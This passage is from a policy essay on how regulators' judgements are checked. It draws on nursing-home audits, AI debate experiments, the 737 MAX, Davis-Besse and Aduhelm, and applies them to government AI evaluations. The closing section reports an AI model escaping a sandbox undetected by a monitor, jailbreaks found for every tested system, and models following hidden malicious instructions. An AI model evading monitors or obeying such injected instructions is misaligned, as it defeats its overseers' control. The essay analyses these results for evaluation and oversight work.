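King County later introduced public restaurant ratings. Ho and Elias report that inspectors then began to cite fewer critical violations, although a separate team of observers, who gave restaurant owners no reports, saw no matching improvement in food handling. The inspectors had apparently become more lenient once a citation could damage a restaurant's public rating. An AI evaluator might likewise hesitate to report a borderline result that would automatically delay a release. As a safeguard, evaluators could record their measurements before anyone works out the consequences.

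Peer review one day a week also takes up a fifth of an inspector's working hours. A small unit such as CAISI might struggle to spare that time, although its evaluators could read each other's logs instead of running every test together. Peer review can correct honest inconsistency, but because colleagues share an employer, it offers little protection against capture or pretext, where the pressure comes from the top of the agency.

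### Re-inspecting nursing homes

The US government has run back-checks on nursing-home inspections for decades. State inspectors visit each home about once a year on behalf of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that pays for much of the care. Federal law requires CMS to monitor these inspections in at least 5% of each state's homes. Federal staff either accompany the state team or inspect the home again independently.

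Federal teams carried out 1,139 of these independent re-inspections between fiscal years 2002 and 2008. In 161 of them, or about 14%, they found at least one serious fault that the state had missed, according to *Nursing Homes* (2010), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. A serious fault means that residents were harmed or were at risk of death or serious injury. The annual rate for serious faults ranged from 11.1% to 17.5%, with no clear trend. In South Dakota, federal teams found missed serious faults in 5 of 14 homes. Federal teams found less serious missed faults in about 70% of all the re-inspections.

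These figures come from an audit, not an experiment. CMS did not choose the homes at random, so the 14% may not apply to other homes. There was also no comparison group to show whether back-checks made state inspectors more careful.

The 14% is the share of checked homes where inspectors missed a serious fault, not the share of serious faults they missed. According to GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2008), states cited about one in five homes for serious faults. If the 14% held for all homes, and every missed fault was in a home where the state had found nothing serious, then about 34% of homes would have serious faults and the states would have overlooked two-fifths of those homes entirely. If the missed faults were all in homes already cited for another serious fault, the states would have overlooked none of the homes. Anyone who publishes the results of back-checks on an AI agency should say which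 of these rates they are reporting.

A home can also change between two inspections. CMS wants the federal team to arrive within 10 to 30 working days and to include at least half of the residents in the state team's sample. For each new fault, the federal team must decide whether the state inspectors should have cited it on the evidence they had.

A second team of AI evaluators should ask the same question. The model will not change if the developer keeps the original version, but elicitation methods improve quickly, and the second team might succeed with a technique that nobody knew when the first team ran its tests. The first finding would then be wrong, and the agency should correct it, but the error would not be evidence of careless work.

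Federal staff who accompanied the state teams saw weaknesses in how some teams investigated problems and put the evidence together. Better incentives might have helped, but these inspectors also seem to have needed training. GAO found faults in the federal programme too. CMS did not know that a considerable number of re-inspections were missing from its database, and it had no plans to follow up when a state's re-inspections and accompanied visits gave different results.

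The back-checks have since become less independent. Staff shortages led many states to hire contractors for their inspections, according to *CMS Could Improve Oversight of States’ Use of Contract Surveyors* (2026), an audit by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). CMS uses some of the same contractors for its re-inspections, which HHS OIG says raises the risk of conflicts of interest. Few organisations can test frontier models, so an AI agency and the body checking it could easily hire the same firm.

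### The science court

In 1967 the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution to judge scientific disputes that mattered to government. He wanted to separate the scientific questions in a decision from the political and moral ones, have different people act as judges and advocates, and publish the results. A presidential advisory group revived the idea in 1976 as the "science court". Kantrowitz (1977), in *Science Court Experiment*, stressed that it would establish the state of the science and make no recommendations about what to do. It would have worked roughly like this:

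1. Each side in a dispute has a case manager, who submits a list of statements of scientific fact.
2. The judges are scientists from outside the disputed field. They check that the statements contain no value judgements.
3. Each case manager accepts or challenges the other side's statements.
4. The two sides argue over the challenged statements at a public hearing, under a chief judge with a legal adviser.
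5. The court publishes the statements both sides accept, the judges' opinions on the others, and a list of questions that need more research.

The judges would have known more science than Bazelon or Leventhal but less than the witnesses. The court would have had no power over policy, so the plan largely avoided Estlund's question of what gives an expert authority over others.

Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values. "The model completed 7 of 10 attacks on the practice network" is a statement of fact, but "the model is dangerous" also depends on how much danger people should accept. The physicist Barry Casper objected in *Technology Policy and Democracy* (1976) that disputes over technology are rarely about facts alone, so a court limited to facts could draw attention away from the choices that mattered. Others worried that advocates would try to win instead of finding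 the truth, or that the public would treat the judges' opinion as final while the science was still changing.

These objections are stronger against the court's verdicts than against its list of agreed facts. An AI agency and a developer that disagree about a model's safeguards might still agree on which version the agency tested, how long the testers spent and which jailbreaks worked. Publishing those facts would help outsiders even if the judges never ruled on the disputed points.

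No government ever ran a full test of the science court, so nobody found out how often one would be right, and political interest faded after 1977. Minnesota came closest that year, when Governor Rudy Perpich proposed one for a dispute over the safety of a high-voltage power line. The farmers along the route also wanted the court to consider whether the state needed the line, and they and the power companies never agreed on terms. Casper's objection was thus a practical obstacle too, because a side that cares about more than the facts may refuse to take part.

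### Two AI debaters and a less informed judge

AI researchers have since tested a similar procedure on a small scale. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker AI model decides who is right. Proponents hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question the adviser. A judge who hears only from the regulator is in a similar position to the judge in consultancy.

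The best-known early success was *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan and colleagues (2024). Debaters who could read a long story defended different answers to a question about it, and a judge who could not read the story chose between them. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they answered without help. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

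The genuine quotations gave the judges reliable evidence. An agency's test logs could do the same in a dispute about AI, provided both sides could quote from them and the judge could confirm the quotations. If the record were closed, only the agency could quote the evidence.

Later experiments, in which the debaters had no hidden text, produced smaller and less reliable gains. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and asked them to judge factual claims about it. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9% overall, while a single adviser reduced it by 1.3%.

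Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They wrote a hundred pairs of claims about them, each with one true claim and one false one. A judge picked a claim, read a debate of about 600 words between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. The study used 507 human participants across five conditions, as well as several AI judges. Some of the results were:

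| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, voting after a debate with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate clearly helped the judges, but they began below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers had arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. With roughly a hundred people in each condition, the margin of error on the 57.6% is about ten percentage points either way, so the judges may have ended up little better than guessing. The group with a single adviser also started ten points higher, which makes the changes in the two groups harder to compare.

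Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate about one claim helped people judge a different claim on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, a difference that could be due to chance. A minister who hears one good debate about a model's cyber abilities may be no better prepared for the next dispute about them.

The AI judges' performance depended on the model. Chance could explain the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 but not the fall for Gemma, a small open model. Caputo hopes that AI assistants will help judges follow technical records, and these results suggest that a court should first test the assistant it plans to use on cases with known answers. Newer models may be better judges, but the debaters are improving too.

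### Conditions for a useful debate

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested AI judges on code and logic problems, with one model proposing an answer and another criticising it. Debate beat a single adviser only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's points as claims to verify. Debate made no difference in two pairings of models that did not meet these conditions. The judges in those pairings also checked much less once a critic joined in, apparently because they treated its objections as testimony to summarise.

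Human officials could make the same mistake. A minister who receives an agency's finding and a developer's rebuttal might conclude that "experts disagree" without checking anything. If the developer says the agency tested the wrong version of the model, someone should look up the version number. A judge who can order a rerun of a jailbreak, or ask a neutral engineer to open a log, is in a much better position than one who can only listen to each side's arguments.

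In the same experiments, further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable, and a single independent critique gave most of the benefit. If this holds for people, a review of an AI finding could be much cheaper than a science court. The agency would publish its reasoning, one well-informed critic would respond in writing, and a judge would check the points in dispute. The critic would need access to the evidence, though, because a critic who knows no more than the judge adds little.

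Carro and colleagues found that voting worked better than discussion for panels. People's accuracy was 63.0% after reading a debate and 62.2% after they had also discussed it with other judges. Requiring a consensus lowered the accuracy of panels of copies of one AI model from 49.0% to 44.0%. When such panels had no consensus rule, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. The opposite was true in panels of seven judges drawn from five models. Human panels may behave differently, but a review body could easily recruit members from different backgrounds and collect their votes before they talk.

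More confident judges were also more often right. Across the debate and discussion groups, people were right 61% of the time after the debate. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. A tribunal that could answer "we can't tell" would probably make fewer mistakes but leave most disputes undecided. The law would then need a rule for what happens to the agency's finding in the meantime.

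People in real disputes also get to know their judges. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study that trained AI debaters with a weaker model as the judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A developer or an agency that argued every case before the same few people would have time to learn which arguments persuaded them, whether or not those arguments were true. The experiments also matched debaters of equal ability, whereas a large developer could afford far better advocates than a group of citizens who think the regulator has wrongly cleared its model.

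### Disputes with no answer key

The researchers could score these debates because they already knew the right answers. Back-checks and debate both suit findings about AI that a second team can test directly, such as a claim that a model can break into a certain kind of network.

A forecast that releasing a model would add 1% to the yearly chance of a catastrophe is different because no test could confirm it before the decision. After hearing both sides, a lay judge might move from 1% to 3% and feel much more confident. Nobody could tell whether the judge had moved closer to the truth or had just been persuaded by the better speaker. Two expert forecasters might also both be badly wrong, whereas in these experiments one of the two debaters always defended the right answer.

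Breaking such a forecast into parts would help. Researchers can measure how much further novices get with the model than without it, and a second team could repeat the measurement. The number of people who would attempt an attack is mostly guesswork. A review body could rule on the measurement and publish the estimated number of attackers as an assumption, along with how much the forecast changes if that assumption is wrong. Officials would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

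A review body could also practise on old disputes that later evidence has settled, such as the one over leaded petrol, using only the documents available at the time. The cases would have to be obscure enough that the judges did not remember the outcome, which might also be in an AI assistant's training data. A good score would be some reason to trust the body, but it would probably overstate how well the body would judge a forecast of catastrophe, because disputes that evidence has settled may be easier than those it hasn't.

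## Past disputes over regulators' judgements in aviation, nuclear power, medicine and auditing

In some past disputes over a regulator's judgement, the right answer later became clear, and official inquiries then established what the regulator had known. In four of the five disputes described here, critics said the regulator had been too lenient or had relied on a check that no longer worked. In the fifth, airlines accused European authorities of overreacting when they closed their airspace because of volcanic ash, but later research partly supported the authorities.

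### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX as safe to fly in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

Both crashes involved new software called MCAS, which Boeing had added because the plane's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor on the fuselage showed that the nose was pointing too high. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

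The FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's own employees to decide on its behalf whether parts of a new plane's design meet FAA rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes several occasions when these employees failed to tell the FAA something important. In 2013 one of them agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an older system, which would avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. In 2016 one raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, both of which contributed to the crashes, but did not tell the FAA.

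Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, and had found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. No rule required Boeing to tell the FAA about the test.

The committee's Democratic majority staff needed 18 months, about 600,000 pages of records, two dozen official interviews and help from whistleblowers to establish this. They blamed the FAA's failures on regulatory capture, though much of their evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that the FAA did not know what Boeing knew. That explanation fits less well with cases they found involving other Boeing designs, in which FAA managers sided with the company against the agency's own technical experts.

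The FAA made a second judgement after the first crash, when it told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. An internal FAA analysis from December 2018 estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life. The public did not see that figure until a congressional hearing a year later. After the second crash, China, the EU and Canada grounded the plane before the FAA did. Foreign regulators were the fastest check on the FAA, but they had largely accepted its original certification of the plane.

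A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the Boeing employees who act on the agency's behalf, and requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. The MAX returned to service in the United States after 20 months. European officials reviewed the design themselves before letting it fly again. The FAA still delegates work to Boeing. In 2019 it took back the job of signing off each new MAX, but in September 2025 it began sharing that job with Boeing again.

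### The Davis-Besse reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made its own estimate of the risk at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In August 2001 it asked operators of certain reactors to inspect their nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) reported that cracked nozzles were already a documented problem at other plants. Operators had to inspect by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. An inspection meant shutting down the reactor, and Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until a refuelling stop at the end of March.

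NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but the agency then accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002. In March, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole through six inches of steel in the lid. Only a thin stainless steel lining, not designed to hold the pressure, kept the cooling water in.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reconstructs the NRC's estimate. The agency multiplied two numbers:

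- the chance that a nozzle would fail and cause a leak of coolant: 0.02 a year, or 1 in 50
- the chance that such a leak would damage the reactor core: 0.0027, or about 1 in 370

The product is 0.000054 a year, or about 1 in 18,500. The NRC put the added risk for the seven extra weeks at about 1 in 200,000, although multiplying the yearly figure by 7/52 gives nearer 1 in 140,000. Its guidance for temporarily relaxing a plant's technical rules suggested a limit of 1 in 2 million, so by its own estimate the NRC had accepted ten times the suggested risk. Officials replied that the situation was temporary and they had allowed much higher risks elsewhere.

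GAO hired three engineering professors to check the calculation. They concluded that the estimate was too low, mainly because it left out corrosion, and that a proper range of uncertainty would have been so wide that the number was nearly useless. FirstEnergy had supplied the second of the two inputs. The NRC's inspectors had seen boric acid on the lid and air monitors clogged with it, but had not realised what these meant. In 2006 FirstEnergy admitted that its employees had made false statements to the NRC, and paid $28 million to settle the case.

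GAO showed that the estimate was flawed but could not determine whether the decision had been reasonable. In September 2001 NRC staff had judged that the plant failed four of the agency's five safety principles. GAO found no record of how FirstEnergy's later promises had changed that judgement. One official dismissed some of the promises as "window dressing". NRC did not send FirstEnergy its reasons until a year after the decision.

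The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that the agency had let Davis-Besse run a few weeks longer largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Nine days later the NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, replied on behalf of all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2003). He agreed that staff should have written down their reasons sooner, but called the other findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He wrote that staff had unanimously agreed that the nozzle cracks posed no significant safety concern for those few weeks, and that nobody had known about the corrosion. GAO found nothing in the files to support or refute the claim about cost, which a better record might have settled.

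Both sides claimed that the inspection had proved them right. Meserve pointed out that the cracks were of the size and type the staff had predicted, and that none was an immediate hazard. NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, argued that the same cracks and leaks vindicated the staff who had wanted the plant shut. These claims can both be true, because the cracks could break the rules without being an immediate hazard. Neither claim covers the hole, which was the real danger and which the NRC had left out of its estimate. An AI agency could make a similar mistake if it correctly found that a model cannot help build a weapon but overlooked the model's ability to break into networks.

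### Aduhelm

In June 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. The agency's panel of outside experts had advised against approval seven months earlier.

Biogen had run two large trials of the same design and stopped both in 2019, when an early analysis suggested that neither would succeed. Fuller data then showed that in one trial patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, they did slightly worse than the placebo group. The FDA asked the panel whether the first trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. An FDA statistician had also concluded that the data did not show a benefit.

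The FDA then approved Aduhelm on a different claim. Its accelerated approval procedure lets it accept a measurable effect that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Aduhelm cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Officials had told the panel that they were not using amyloid in this way, so its members never voted on the claim behind the approval. Three of them resigned. A panel reviewing an AI agency's work could have the same problem if it examined a finding that a model can carry out cyberattacks and the agency then acted on a test score that only predicts that ability.

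The panel had access to the trial results and met in public, so outsiders could follow the scientific dispute from the start. The FDA's dealings with Biogen took longer to come out. After journalists reported an informal meeting between an FDA official and a Biogen executive, the FDA's acting head asked the health department's inspector general to investigate. In December 2022, staff of two House committees reported in *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* that the FDA and Biogen had held at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in a year, not all of which the FDA had properly recorded.

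Other bodies limited the effect of the FDA's approval of Aduhelm without overturning it. European regulators declined to approve the drug. In April 2022 Medicare, the US health programme for older people, restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials. Biogen dropped the drug in 2024. Congress has also allowed the FDA to require that a follow-up trial be under way before granting accelerated approval.

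It is still unclear whether the FDA was wrong about amyloid. Lecanemab, a later drug that also clears amyloid, slowed decline by 27% in a large trial, although some doctors doubt that patients would notice the difference. Biogen ended Aduhelm's follow-up trial when it dropped the drug, so that trial will not answer the question.

### The volcanic ash closure

On 14 April 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull began sending ash towards Europe. Authorities across much of the continent closed their airspace over the following days. Under international guidance, pilots were to avoid ash altogether, because nobody had agreed on a safe concentration. The authorities relied on maps from Britain's Met Office that forecast where the ash would spread. Airlines cancelled about 100,000 flights in a week, disrupting travel for some 10 million passengers.

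The guidance reflected two near-disasters. Ash shut down all four engines of a British Airways jumbo jet near Java in 1982 and of a KLM jumbo jet over Alaska in 1989. Both crews restarted their engines and landed safely. But they had flown into thick ash fairly close to a volcano, and the ash over Germany in 2010 was much thinner. The authorities had few measurements of its concentration and did not know how much ash an engine could tolerate.

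Airlines ran their own tests. Lufthansa flew ten planes without passengers from Munich to Frankfurt on 17 April. British Airways flew a jumbo jet the next day with its chief executive on board. Their engineers reported no damage, and the airlines demanded that the authorities reopen the airspace.

These flights showed that the air would not necessarily wreck an engine, but they could not show that normal traffic would be safe. Even if 26% of flights suffered damage, ten test flights would all escape it about one time in twenty. A hundred flights without damage would still be consistent with a damage rate of 3%. Europe normally had about 28,000 flights a day, so a rate of one in a thousand, far too low for the tests to detect, would have meant 28 damaged planes a day. A developer that cites a few trouble-free trials of an AI model offers similar evidence.

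Engineers can also miss damage. In 2000 a NASA research plane passed through thin ash from another Icelandic volcano. The crew noticed no problem with the engines and a first inspection found nothing, but a later examination found clogged cooling passages. On 15 April 2010, Finnish fighter jets flew through the new ash shortly before Finland closed its airspace, and inspectors found melted ash inside an engine.

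Later research supports parts of each side's case. *Characterization of Eyjafjallajökull volcanic ash particles and a protocol for rapid risk assessment* (Gislason and colleagues, 2011) found that ash that fell in Iceland on 15 April was exceptionally sharp and hard, and likely to melt inside a jet engine. It concluded that the concerns about aviation had been well founded. But the airlines mainly disputed the amount of ash rather than its type. Ansmann and colleagues (2010) used lasers on the ground to estimate a peak ash concentration of about 1 milligram per cubic metre over Leipzig. Schumann and colleagues (2011) reported that a German research plane had spent about an hour in roughly a fifth of that concentration without engine damage.

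Britain reopened its airspace on the evening of 20 April, after regulators and engine makers agreed that planes could fly in concentrations of up to 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre. Much of the closed airspace over central Europe would probably have stayed open under that limit, so the airlines had a good case that the closure was too broad and lasted too long. But the new limit does not prove that the initial closure was wrong. The authorities had good reason to fear the ash and, without measurements or an agreed limit, could not tell which parts of the sky were safe. The engine makers who helped set the limit were also under heavy commercial pressure.

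Officials are easiest to fault for what they did before the eruption. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee reported in 2011 that the British government had dropped this kind of disruption from its risk assessment, despite warnings from earth scientists. If regulators had agreed on a limit beforehand and kept research aircraft ready, they could have checked the forecasts within a day or two. Before an AI agency imposes a restriction, it could similarly decide what result would lead it to lift that restriction.

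### KPMG and the secret inspection lists

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Each year it examines a sample of each large firm's audits and keeps its selection secret beforehand so the firm cannot tidy up the files. In 2013 and 2014 its inspectors found serious faults in about half the KPMG audits they examined.

In 2015 KPMG hired one of the board's officials, who brought confidential inspection plans with him. Another official leaked information and then joined him at KPMG. A third, who was still at the board and wanted a job at KPMG, passed on lists of the audits inspectors would examine. KPMG partners used the lists to review those audits again and improve the files before the inspectors arrived.

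A leak like this makes a sample misleading. Suppose half of a firm's audits are faulty, and the firm repairs four in five of the faulty ones on the list. The inspectors would find faults in 10% of the audits they examined, while half of the others would still be faulty. The board could have caught this by adding a few audits to the sample at the last moment and comparing their results with those of the listed audits.

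The leaks continued for almost two years. In February 2017 a KPMG partner learned from colleagues that inspectors had chosen one of her audits, and she reported the leak. The firm then told the regulators, dismissed six people and later paid a $50 million penalty to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board. The commission replaced all the board's members at the end of 2017.

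AI agencies are vulnerable to the same kind of leak, because they recruit from the companies they test and their staff may want to go back. An evaluator who moved to a developer would know the agency's secret test questions and roughly how its testers look for jailbreaks.

### When public bodies do the checking themselves

Boeing's employees did some of the FAA's checking, which raises the question of when officials should do it all themselves. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked for a pattern in nine auditing regimes, nearly all of them American. They divided an audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies did more of this work where:

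- mistakes could badly harm outsiders
- the risks were poorly understood
- checking a company's claims was expensive
- the information was sensitive

Government involvement also tended to be greater where a few companies dominated the industry. It was highest in aviation and nuclear plant cybersecurity. For radio devices, where the possible harm is smaller and there are far too many products for officials to test, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials check the auditors.

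Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take a direct part in AI tests that involve critical risks and require deep access to a model, while private auditors could check a developer's management and security under public supervision. They estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public staff for this. They reached this rough estimate by counting the officials who do similar work in other industries and scaling the numbers to an AI industry with revenue of $25 billion. The result was 100 to 200 people based on medical devices, 600 to 900 based on aviation, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. The nuclear figure is extrapolated from a team of only about 40.

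The comparison of audit regimes did not measure whether any of them worked. It assumed that a regime is effective when the auditor suits the conditions. The 737 MAX shows why that assumption is risky, because a regulator can take part in every stage of an audit and still depend on the company to point out what matters. Aviation ranks near the top for public involvement, yet the FAA certified the plane without understanding its MCAS flight-control software.

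The Davis-Besse nuclear plant offers a different warning, because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did its own calculation there and got it wrong. More public staff can improve a regulator's checks on companies, but somebody else still has to check the staff's work. In the nuclear example that Stein and colleagues describe in detail, the bodies that audit the regulator are also public.

### Inspectors general and accident investigators

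Large US agencies have an inspector general, an internal watchdog who can demand the agency's records and who reports to both Congress and the agency's head. At Davis-Besse, the NRC's inspector general had no part in the decision but used this access to reconstruct it within a year. But an inspector general can only make recommendations, and the NRC rejected most of the findings.

A second inquiry at the NRC, into the corrosion its staff had missed in 2000, met less resistance. In *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S* (2004), Samuel Collins agreed on the agency's behalf that its programmes needed improvement. In *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (2004), the inspector general, Hubert Bell, noted that the agency had acknowledged an "institutional failure". Officials may have found it easier to admit missing something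 than to admit putting a company's finances first. Investigators in the second inquiry also had physical evidence of the failure, whereas those in the first had to infer a motive from sparse records.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is more independent of an agency than the agency's own inspector general, because it works for Congress. It could also hire its own engineers. Even so, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected two of GAO's five recommendations, including one for specific guidance on when to shut down a plant.

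An inspector general is a weak protection against pretext when the pressure comes from the White House, because the president can dismiss inspectors general. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

Accident investigators have a different advantage, because much of their evidence does not come from the regulator. The US National Transportation Safety Board is independent of the FAA, and Indonesian investigators led the inquiry into the first MAX crash. Flight recorders and wreckage let investigators trace a crash to a sensor and a piece of software without relying on the certification papers. Investigators too can only make recommendations, and they normally start work after an accident or a near miss.

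The logs an AI developer keeps are the nearest thing to a flight recorder for its model. Even with its logs, OpenAI needed five days to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own test. An AI accident investigator would need a legal right to those logs and a rule that stopped developers from deleting them.

### The five questions applied

| Case | What was the claim? | What record was there? | Who else could see it? | Who could redo the work or rule on it? | Did it change the outcome in time? |
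| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 737 MAX | The design met the safety rules | Extensive, but much of it was at Boeing | Investigators, after the crashes | Foreign regulators and accident investigators | No, 346 people had died |
| Davis-Besse | Seven more weeks were safe enough | Thin, with reasons given a year late | The inspector general and GAO | GAO's engineers, for the risk estimate | No, the plant had already shut |
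| Aduhelm | Clearing amyloid would probably help patients | Good on the trials, poor on meetings with Biogen | The expert panel and the public, then Congress | The panel and European regulators | Partly, when Medicare limited coverage ten months later |
| Volcanic ash | Flying in the forecast ash was unsafe | Public forecasts, few measurements | Airlines and scientists | Research aircraft and engine makers | Yes, within a week |
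| KPMG | The inspected audits were a fair sample | Secret lists, which officials leaked | KPMG, improperly | The board, had it known | No, the leaks lasted almost two years |

The ash dispute moved fastest, partly because the closure cost the airlines money every hour and they could use their planes to run tests. Passengers on the MAX had no comparable way to contest its certificate.

We cannot estimate from these cases how often regulators are wrong, because inquiries tend to follow disasters and scandals. NRC officials told GAO that they used the process behind the Davis-Besse decision for about 1,500 licensing decisions a year, and hardly any of those led to an inquiry. Some were probably mistakes that did no visible harm. Many others were presumably correct, but a correct decision to ground a plane or close a reactor is hard to confirm because the accident it prevented never happened.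 A regulator that wrongly keeps a useful drug off the market may also avoid an inquiry, since the patients the drug would have helped seldom know who they are.

That same winter, the NRC let one other high-risk reactor, unit 2 of the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan, miss the December deadline. The reactor shut down for inspection in January, and nobody found a hole in the lid. The decision to allow the delay never became well known.

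## What an outsider can verify in a government evaluation of an AI model

A government evaluation of an AI model has six steps. Testers choose a threat, get access to the model, try to bring out what it can do, score its attempts, compare the scores with those of other models and draw a conclusion about risk. An outsider can check some of these steps just by reading the report carefully, but needs the model itself and a lot of computing power to check the others.

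### From the choice of threat to the score

In 2025 CAISI, the US testing unit, evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. President Trump's AI Action Plan required federal evaluations of foreign AI systems, as CADE Project's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* notes, so the choice to evaluate foreign models was political.

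In one test, DeepSeek's models echoed Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*. This is reasonable to measure, but a test about Chinese politics cannot show whether American models slant their answers about American politics. An outsider can raise that objection without running a model, but to develop it they would need to know which other threats the agency considered and why it dropped them.

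Outsiders' access to the tested models varies widely. A university can run the DeepSeek models that CAISI tested, because their weights are public. With a closed model, most outsiders can use only the public product, which the developer may have changed since the test. Anthropic's Fable 5, whose safeguards CAISI has also tested, is one example.

Some recent British results are even harder to repeat. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that AISI used a pre-release version with the safeguards switched off. AISI also gave results for a newer model under the code name DERWENT without naming its developer, and outsiders can't repeat those tests without knowing which model it is.

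The details in a report matter most for elicitation, the step of getting a model to perform as well as it can. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in 2026, NIST published many of these details. The testers used the settings that DeepSeek recommends, with the model's reasoning at its maximum. They reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, to rule out a mistake in their set-up. The matching score shows that the model was running properly, but not that the testers got its best performance on tasks with many steps. For those tasks, they capped how much text the model could process at 500,000 or a million "weighted tokens", depending on the task. A critic who thinks the cap was too low can double it and see whether the scores rise.

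When testers look for jailbreaks, the result depends on their skill as well as on the model. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's summary of the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, says the institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. The time it took to find a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any request, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement. To judge that figure, a reader would want to know how many people attacked each model and how experienced they were. If a single team attacked each model, part of the difference could be luck.

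Scoring can change a result even when everyone agrees on what the model did. In one of the December tests, AISI told models to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. A program monitored their actions but had no access to their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. But AISI left out the runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of the total. If those runs are counted as failures to escape, the rate falls to about 16% (0.36 × 0.45).

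The 45% rate suggests what might happen if someone got the model to stop refusing, and the 16% rate is how often this version escaped undetected when told to. Readers can work out the 16% only because AISI disclosed the refusals. To compare the earlier models on the same basis, they would need those models' refusal rates too.

### Comparisons and conclusions

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. BABL AI reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 was 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material it was working on. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of harmful requests when testers used a jailbreak, against 8% for the American models.

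A ratio such as "12 times" is hard to assess without the counts behind it. Suppose testers hijacked one model in 36 of 60 runs and another in 3 of 60. The ratio would be 12, but because the second model failed so few times, the 95% interval would run from about 4 to 37. The first model would still be clearly worse, but how much worse would be uncertain.

The models must also be in a comparable state. Developers of closed models can run extra filters on their own servers, whereas someone who downloads DeepSeek's weights gets none. Test results might therefore differ partly because of the software around the models. One of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, also has public weights. Comparing it with DeepSeek's models avoids this problem, and an outside laboratory could repeat the whole comparison.

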